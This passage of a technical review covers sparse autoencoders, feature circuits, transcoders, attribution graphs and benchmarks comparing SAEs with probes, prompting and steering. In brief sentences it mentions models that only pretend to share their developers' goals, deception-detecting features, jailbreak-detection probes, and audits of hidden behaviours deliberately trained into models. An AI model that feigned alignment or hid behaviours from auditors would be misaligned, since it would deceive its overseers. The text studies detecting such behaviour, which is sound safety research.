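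A further experiment tested the labels. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 features and judged from each feature's behaviour that 55 were irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its predictions matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to chance, down from 87.4%. The labels were thus good enough as a group to predict the effect of an edit, though the result doesn't show that each of the 55 was right.

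Feature circuits can also reveal that what looks like one task is two. In a group of texts where the next word is "to", one set of features responded to words that "to" can directly follow, as in "excited to", and another responded to objects before it, as in "asked us to". Rai and colleagues found that a circuit of larger components can combine two mechanisms and still score well, so the smaller nodes in feature circuits are an advantage here.

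### Scoring a dictionary on a circuit that is already known

Marks and colleagues had no independent account of the variables their model uses. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used the IOI circuit, where existing research identifies three properties that matter: the name that occurs once (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of them comes first (Pos). They built a supervised dictionary from these properties and compared SAEs against it.

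Their supervised dictionary approximates an activation on a sentence $p$ as

$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\mathrm{IO}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{S}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{Pos}(p)}.$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over all sentences. The vector for "IO is Mary" is the average over sentences where Mary is the correct answer, minus $\bar{a}$. The other vectors are calculated the same way. Each sentence therefore has exactly three active features, and their meanings are known in advance.

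Makelov and colleagues then ran three tests at the places in the circuit where groups of heads pass on information.

The approximation test checks whether the dictionary captures what the task requires. To test sufficiency, it replaces the activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the logit difference remains. To test necessity, it keeps only the average and the error term. If performance then falls as far as it does with the average alone, the error term contained nothing useful for the task.

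The control test checks whether the dictionary separates the three properties. To change the correct answer from John to Mary, a researcher subtracts one supervised vector and adds another:

$$a' = a + u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}} - u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{John}}.$$

The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it does with the activation from a sentence that has Mary in that position. With an SAE, Makelov and colleagues allowed changes to two features in total. They also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. Otherwise, an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order could pass by overwriting everything at once, without separating anything.

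The interpretability test scores how well the set of sentences on which a feature fires matches a set with a simple description, such as "IO is Mary". The score combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose Mary is the answer in 100 sentences. If a feature fires on 80 of them and on 20 other sentences, its precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is its $F_1$ score. Many SAE features scored above 0.8 for at least one description. Makelov and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory because they searched many possible descriptions for each feature and kept the best.

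Standard SAEs trained on activations from IOI sentences did well on approximation but poorly on control, so a dictionary can preserve everything the task needs without separating the task's variables. The later gated and TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary on control, especially when the researchers could choose features for each edit regardless of their labels. An SAE whose directions were left at their random starting values did much worse, which shows that the others had learned something relevant to the task during training.

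The successful SAEs were tailored to the task, however. They were trained on IOI sentences, and the TopK version used three active features per activation, the same as the number of properties. Standard SAEs trained on general text, the kind researchers normally have when they claim to have found a feature, did worse on both approximation and control. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties themselves and that the method requires a task that is already understood. An SAE that fails the test might have divided the activations in a different but equally good way, although the researchers tried to allow for this by letting the edits use any features.

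### Separate scores for circuits and variables

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extends this sort of comparison to several tasks and models. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and scores circuits and variables separately.

For circuits, Mueller and colleagues score the method of finding them and not a single result. The method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

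$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different qualities, which CPR and CMD measure separately. CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit's performance is from the model's own, so zero is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 outperforms the model, which raises CPR. The extra 0.2 also raises CMD, and it is treated as a fault because the circuit has probably left out components that work against the right answer.

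To locate a variable, a method must identify a place in the model and a set of features there that represent a quantity in a proposed algorithm. When adding 12 and 9, one such quantity is the 1 carried into the tens column. Adding 12 and 5 involves no carry. If a researcher copies only the carry features from the run on 12 + 5 into the run on 12 + 9, the algorithm predicts that the model will answer 11 instead of 21, because the ones digit stays the same and the tens digit loses the carry. The score reflects how often the model's behavior matches the algorithm's predictions.

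The best method for finding variables was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the variable to learn directions that behave correctly under such swaps. SAE features did no better than neurons, which Mueller and colleagues define as the ordinary coordinates of the activation vector. Losing to a supervised method is excusable, because an SAE gets no information about the variable during training. Failing to beat neurons is more damaging, because SAEs are supposed to improve on them.

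A later competition used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions in training brought substantial improvements in finding variables, so some variables may not correspond to a single direction. But a powerful method might compute a quantity that the model itself never extracts, the same worry that led Bricken and colleagues to prefer simple SAEs.

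### Faults in the dictionary

A circuit of features inherits any fault in its dictionary. Suppose a model has one variable for Texas, but the SAE splits it into one feature for Texas in geography and another for Texas in sport. A circuit for a question about state capitals would contain only the geography feature. It could pass every faithfulness test and still lead researchers to conclude that the model has a separate variable for Texas as a place. These tests can't correct the error, because they use the features the dictionary provides.

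Lamsiyah and colleagues add that estimates of how strongly one feature affects another only help researchers choose which connections to test. To establish a circuit, researchers have to edit the earlier feature and check that the later one changes as predicted.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes activations and leaves the computation to the model's own weights. To work out how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, a researcher has to approximate the effect of many nonlinear neurons. A transcoder makes this easier. It has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and tries to predict the MLP's output:

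$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\,d_i \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder. The transcoder's features connect to one another through weighted sums, apart from the ReLU in each feature.

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built attribution graphs, each of which describes how a model responds to one prompt. They used transcoders that write to several later layers, added error nodes for what the transcoders missed, and held the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. This let them divide the input to each feature into contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.

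They scored a graph in two ways. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output entirely through features. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature A, 30% from feature B and 10% from an error node. If B depends only on the prompt, but half of A's input comes from errors, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The completeness score measures how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error, so a path that passes through one error node still counts in part. This definition of completeness differs from both the one in the IOI test and the one Marks and colleagues used.

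Neither score involves an intervention on the original model, so the Anthropic researchers also ran perturbation checks. They suppressed or strengthened groups of features in the model and compared the changes in later features and in the output with the graph's predictions. In their best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas lie between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

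These checks matter because the scores measure only how well the graph accounts for the replacement. A graph could have no errors and still describe a computation that the model doesn't perform.

### The right outputs from a different mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen. The model in his example computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

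$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each number $x_i$ in the input is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. If $x_i$ is 0.7, the first term gives 0.7 and the second gives 0. If $x_i$ is −0.7, the first term gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. A transcoder trained on this model learns nearly the same features, one for each sign of each number, so it has recovered the real mechanism.

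Olah then made a single change to the training data. In 5% of cases the input was always the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The model stayed exactly as it was and had no special treatment for $p$. But the transcoder now learned an additional feature of the form

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

which recognises $p$ and writes out the answer to it. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, the feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on $p$ and contributes the correct output, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers had shifted so that they were inactive on $p$.

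The sparsity penalty explains the change. The real mechanism needs three active features on $p$, while the memorised answer needs only one. With enough repetition, the smaller penalty on $p$ outweighs the disadvantage of adding a feature. Olah found that the effect depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

The memorised answer is correct on $p$, but it gives the wrong reasons. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the model's first output becomes 0.9 and the others stay at 1. The activation of the memorising feature drops to 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so all three outputs become 0.9. The difference is visible in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers near $p$, the Jacobians of the model and the feature are

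$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In a graph built from this transcoder, each output would depend on all three inputs. A researcher would conclude that the model detects a familiar pattern, when it processes each number independently.

As a possible remedy, Olah added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians, $\lVert J_{\text{model}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Calculating this in full would take a lot of computation, but the difference between $J_{\text{model}}v$ and $J_{\text{transcoder}}v$ for random vectors $v$ gives an estimate that takes little. The penalty removed the memorising feature, though the features for the repeated point stayed slightly distorted.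 The penalty has weaknesses in larger models. Features with large weights could change the transcoder's Jacobian while barely activating, and superposition probably adds small entries to the model's Jacobian that the transcoder should not copy.

Olah calls all this very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. He also points out that a transcoder has to predict the model's real activations after each layer, which limits how far its mechanism can differ from the model's. The example shows that accurate outputs and sparse features can't rule out the wrong mechanism, even with only one layer, but it doesn't show that attribution graphs are usually wrong. Perturbing the input near $p$ would expose the fault, so the perturbation checks are better evidence for a graph than its scores.

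Circuits made from SAE features are less prone to this problem because the model's own weights still perform every step. Olah says a description of activations can be awkward without misrepresenting what they contain. Marks and colleagues' circuits may have badly chosen nodes, but they can't contain a computation that the SAE substituted for an MLP's.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

If circuits built from neurons are as small and faithful as those built from features, finding a feature in a circuit is weaker evidence that the model needs features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. They repeated the subject–verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes.

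Arora and colleagues first changed what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues had used the coordinates of each component's output, which in an MLP come after a final matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so gives individual neurons a special status. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect, using RelP, which treats every nonlinear step as linear for the given input when it calculates gradients. They ran the final tests on the unmodified model.

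With both changes, circuits of around 200 neurons had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons matched SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. The comparison with the 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M is loose because the models differ, but the hundredfold improvement was measured within Llama. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, so these circuits need no error nodes.

Arora and colleagues then looked for the Dallas circuit in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups resembling Anthropic's, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. They could also make the model answer most of 50 similar questions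 with the state instead of its capital by changing a single "say a capital" neuron.

These results don't show that neurons are the model's real variables. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they say a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily. When they also pruned connections, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to keep over 80% of the performance. A group of neurons with one label may play the same role as a single feature, in which case the dictionary would still be a useful summary.

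But the results do remove an argument for features. The small size of feature circuits had seemed to show that SAEs find units closer to the model's own, but part of that advantage in size came from a weak comparison. The raters' preference for features over neurons has the same problem, because the neurons they saw were also coordinates of component outputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that researchers should establish what the SAE basis adds. Arora and colleagues suggest including a circuit of ordinary MLP neurons as a standard comparison, which would test this.

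### Features outside any circuit

Almost no features belong to a circuit that anyone has tested. The dictionaries for Pythia-70M together contain about 620,000 features, and the circuit that Marks and colleagues examined most closely has 86 nodes, some of which are error terms rather than features. A circuit of that size would include a much smaller proportion of the features in a dictionary of 34 million.

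Automation can increase the number of circuits. Marks and colleagues grouped texts by the activity they produce inside the model and generated circuits for thousands of these groups without choosing the tasks by hand. But they describe evaluating those circuits as an open problem, so the features in them belong to circuits that have not been tested. Some features recur across circuits. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features, so evidence from one also bears on the other.

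Some features would go much longer than others without a tested circuit. Researchers can most easily test circuits on tasks with matched pairs of sentences and a single right answer, such as verb agreement. It is much harder to write two prompts that differ only in whether the model is being deceptive, so a feature for deception might stay untested for a long time.

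## The case for judging features by their practical use

Researchers could still test a deception feature as a deception detector even if it belongs to no tested circuit. They could run it on new conversations, count how often it catches deception, and compare the result with the simplest alternative. People who favour this kind of test care more about whether features, or circuits, let anyone do something that simpler methods can't than about whether a feature is a unit of the model or a step in a mechanism.

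### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and published a large collection of them, Gemma Scope. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why the team was turning to other research. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, and the team wasn't sure such a list exists. An imperfect tool could still be valuable if researchers could use it to discover, for example, that a model was only pretending to share its developers' goals. But the team reasoned that if SAEs will eventually be good enough for that, they should already make something new possible on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability.

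Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to do well on the new prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

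The linear probe instead generalized better than the SAE features. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was above 0.99 even on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't even fit the training data. About 20 features together could fit it, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. The SAEs' reconstructions also lacked some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on them had an AUC 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, but only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts.

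Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had found similar failures, and the few successes mostly involved niche tasks. They still expected SAEs to help researchers explore unexplained behaviour. A later Google DeepMind post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, extended the approach to interpretability as a whole. The team now chooses problems it thinks matter for developing advanced AI safely, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and to design new ones only when those fail. This advice applies to circuits as much as to features.

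One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. This is a good reason not to let today's tasks decide which research is worth doing, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular feature already detects deception well.

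### Probes on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might be a poor task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those features. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind study, so the results aren't fully independent.

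Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that wins on a given test by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods. Let $B$ be the ordinary probes and $S$ the SAE probes, and let $p^*$ be whichever available probe does best on separate validation data. The gain is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*_{B \cup S}\big) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*_{B}\big).$$

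Adding SAE probes to the set of candidates can lower performance, because the probe that does best on the validation data may do worse on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no meaningful advantage on average under difficult conditions, where they had seemed more likely to help. In separate tests, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Validation data with wrong labels can't reliably pick the best probe, so in the label test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. Smith and colleagues read these results a little more favourably, suggesting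 that SAEs might still have an advantage when labels are very noisy or data very scarce.

SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase. This practical test revealed a lack of sensitivity that wouldn't have shown up in a list of English texts that strongly activate the feature.

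Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. It raised the SAE probes' win rate against the baselines to 19.6%, from 2.2% when they read only the last token. But the baseline probes were still reading only the last token. When the researchers let them combine information from the whole prompt too, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong baseline.

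### Steering toward a concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering. They took concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features, 500 for each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses expressing it, and the supervised methods were trained on these and 72 ordinary ones. The detection test included deliberately confusing cases that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about dental bridges for a concept about bridges over rivers.

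For steering, the model had to follow an unrelated instruction while working in the concept. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$), and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent response about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question therefore scores 0, although it would look like a success in a demonstration of clamping.

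Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by finetuning (training the model further). The best methods for detection included difference-in-means, which takes the average activation with the concept, subtracts the average without it, and uses the result as a direction. SAEs weren't competitive on either test. The comparison favoured SAEs in one respect, because every concept came from the label of an SAE feature. But the other methods had labelled examples, while the SAEs relied on automatic labels, some of which may have been wrong.

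Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that much of the poor result comes from the labels. They labelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users had tagged each post by topic. They looked for features that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, discarded those that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each feature separately. With these changes, SAEs came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, but prompting was still better.

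Jørgensen and Hansen's result is the strongest recent one in favour of SAEs for steering, and it shows that AxBench underestimated what some features can do. However, they kept only the concepts for which the dictionary had a good feature, while someone who wants to steer a model usually starts with a concept, which the dictionary may not contain. Their method also uses labelled data, so SAEs lose the advantage of not needing labels. One could use the same labels to compute a difference-in-means direction without an SAE.

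Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs directly with difference-in-means in *CLaS-Bench*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 70 questions in each of 32 languages and tried to make it answer in a chosen language. The table gives the average percentage of answers in the chosen language, a rating of the answers' relevance, and the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | Right language | Relevance | Combined |
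|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means on the residual stream | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Prompting, with the instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |

The SAE version mostly failed because the model didn't switch languages. But the 42-point gap doesn't cleanly measure the harm done by using an SAE. The residual-stream method worked at layer 20 and the SAE version at layer 25, and only five layers had SAEs available. It is also unclear which strength the SAE version used, because *CLaS-Bench* names 15 as the best strength in the text but lists 5 among the settings used. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise conclude that the result favours one complete procedure over another and doesn't isolate the SAE as the cause.

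The SAE version also changed many features at once. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which changing a single feature produced the target language up to 90% of the time, so a well-chosen feature might do better than the benchmark's SAE version. The ranking of the other methods also depends on the model. In a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, prompting in English produced the right language 94.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for difference-in-means.

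### Discovering unknown concepts

All these tests begin with a concept that someone has already chosen. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is the wrong use for SAEs. A supervised method can learn a known concept from examples for probing and steering, whereas the aim of discovery is to find concepts no one has specified. An auditor might want to know what biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher what predicts a health outcome, without a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues say the negative results concern known concepts and recent successes involve unknown ones.

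The studies that reported disappointing results for SAEs also contain examples of such discoveries. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. They corrected this before running the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that often didn't match the labels in an established grammar dataset. They then had three language models label 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label for about 25% of them.

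Kantamneni and colleagues showed that ordinary probes could reveal the same kinds of problem. They ran a linear probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But an SAE feature had already led them to suspect this, so the result doesn't show that they would have noticed the problem with the probe alone. Smith and colleagues were unsure that, without an SAE, they would ever have noticed the problem they found.

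A fair test of discovery would avoid hindsight. The organisers could plant several flaws in a dataset, or train several hidden behaviours into a model, then give some teams an SAE and others a simpler tool, with equal time and computing power. The simpler tools should include a language model prompted to compare samples of text. The organisers would count the planted flaws or behaviours each team found and the false leads it followed, and check any other discoveries on new data. They should also count the time and computing power used to train the SAE, though a team that reuses one SAE for many questions could divide that total among them.

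Success on such a test wouldn't necessarily show that the model itself uses the features. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE trained on one model can find flaws in data intended for another, because the researcher is studying the data rather than the model. The connection to the model matters more when an auditor is looking for that model's hidden behaviors, and anything the auditor finds would still need a causal test.

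### Why usefulness and truth can come apart

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish practical success from other kinds of claim, and it can mislead us about those. A direction may predict harmful intent almost perfectly because it combines many weak clues that the model itself never combines, which Smith and colleagues offer as a possible explanation for their linear probe's success. A feature that steers well still needs separate evidence that it names a variable inside the model, just as a successful prompt would.

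Failure on a practical task is just as hard to interpret as success. Smith and colleagues suggest that their SAE may have missed the relevant directions or learned them badly, or that the model may have no simple variable for harmful intent. In the latter case, even a perfect dictionary would do poorly with only a few features. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that a probe built on a model's true variables might be only slightly better than an ordinary one. A correct account of a mechanism can also be useless for control if the model has backup components, or if every edit that changes the behaviour damages something else.

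Practical tests can't replace tests of whether a model uses a feature. But unlike most evidence about features, they measure success by an outside standard and compare SAEs with other methods that might do better. That comparison is the main evidence for claims that a feature can help detect or control a model's behavior. For claims about mechanism, many failures across different tasks should lower confidence that SAEs find the model's important variables, but a single failure is weak evidence.

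### Circuits under the same test

Some critics would apply the practical standard to all of mechanistic interpretability. The online post *SAE vs. RepE* quotes Dan Hendrycks, who calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and prefers to study patterns of activity across many neurons. Yet the large comparisons cover SAEs, probes, prompts and finetuning, and neither AxBench nor CLaS-Bench includes a circuit. The usual circuit tests compare a circuit with the full model or with random circuits, so they don't show whether a simpler tool would do the same job.

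The IOI circuit would probably do badly if judged by practical use, because GPT-2 small already gets almost every sentence in the task right and there is little to improve. The neuron that Arora and colleagues used to make Llama name states instead of capitals has a similar problem, since a user could just ask for the state.

Circuits made of features have a better case. Marks and colleagues used one to remove a gender shortcut from a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues count this among the few practical successes for SAEs, but note that such studies each examine a single example, with baselines of varying quality. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with circuits for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B. The $F_1$ score for classifying film reviews rose by 37.19 points with one prompt template but by 2.96 with another. If the first template was a bad prompt, rewriting it might have helped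 as much as the circuit did.

Researchers could compare a circuit directly with a linear probe by giving both the same labelled examples and using each to predict which of a model's answers will be wrong. They could also retrain only the circuit's components to correct a fault, and compare the result with retraining the whole model or an equal number of randomly chosen components. Both tests should include prompts unlike those used to find the circuit, since many circuits transfer poorly between versions of a task.

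## Whether features belong to the model or to the dictionary

SAE training starts from random weights. If training again from different random weights produces different features, a claim such as "this model has a feature for Arabic script" may describe the SAE rather than the model. Supporters of a single standard say this variation makes features unreliable. People who judge features by their practical use have less reason to worry, since a feature that detects harmful requests does so whether or not another SAE contains it. But anyone who claims that the model uses a feature needs to know whether another SAE would have learned it.

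### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and this choice affects what the features are. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features took its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it leaves open whether the model has one variable for base64 or three.

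A larger dictionary can have more specific features without being closer to what the network represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and both have length 1, the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2 in the small dictionary and to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ in the large one. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, although the network has no variable for "blue square" and the larger dictionary has no feature for blue.

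Absorption has a similar cause. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Suppose the activation is $(1,0)$ on most words that start with L and $(1,1)$ on "lion". A dictionary with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ describes both cases correctly. On "lion" both features are active, and the penalty is proportional to 2. But the SAE could instead change the second direction to $(1,1)$ and compute

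$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Now "lion" activates only the second feature, and the penalty falls to 1.4. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. But in the second dictionary, the "starts with L" feature is inactive on "lion". If a researcher removed that feature and the model still spelled "lion" correctly, they might conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter for this word, even if it does.

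### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and compared them by moving features from one SAE into another, a method called stitching. If adding a feature from a larger SAE improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

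Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as new if its similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. When they compared the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger one's features (43%) were new. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the new features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. A small dictionary therefore leaves some things out entirely and describes others more coarsely.

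The remaining features overlapped with those of the smaller SAE. Some overlapped with several, as they would if the larger SAE were combining those features like the colours and shapes. To investigate this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, whose inputs are the directions in another SAE's dictionary. It described each of 49,152 features as a combination of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, combined simpler features that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the labels of the simpler features picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

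These results are strong evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE will automatically find the smallest units, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no variable for Einstein. The simpler features explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A model could also use a direction for Einstein that happens to lie close to those for science and German. Testing this would require checking whether later layers respond to the whole direction or separately to its parts.

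### Dictionaries that differ only in their starting weights

When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features had a close match. Paulo and Belrose got a much lower figure. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed.

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, the figure was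 30%.

The similarity threshold of 0.7 is lenient in that it allows two "shared" features to point up to about 46 degrees apart. But few matches would occur by chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A good label doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but the feature matched to it in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

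Much of the gap between 94% and 42% probably comes from the design of the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. They found more overlap with the older design, which combines ReLU with a sparsity penalty, and with smaller dictionaries and longer training. The amount of training may also explain some very low figures in *FaithfulSAE* (2025), for which Cho, Oh and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 to 150 million tokens, a small fraction of what Paulo and Belrose used. With a threshold of 0.7 on the decoder directions alone, their SAEs for GPT-2 shared 54% of their features, but those for Llama 3.1 8B shared only 11%.

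### Single features and the subspaces they span

Comparing two runs can't distinguish a feature that turns up in half of all runs from one that will never turn up again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For a feature with direction $d_i$ in one SAE, they calculated how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction:

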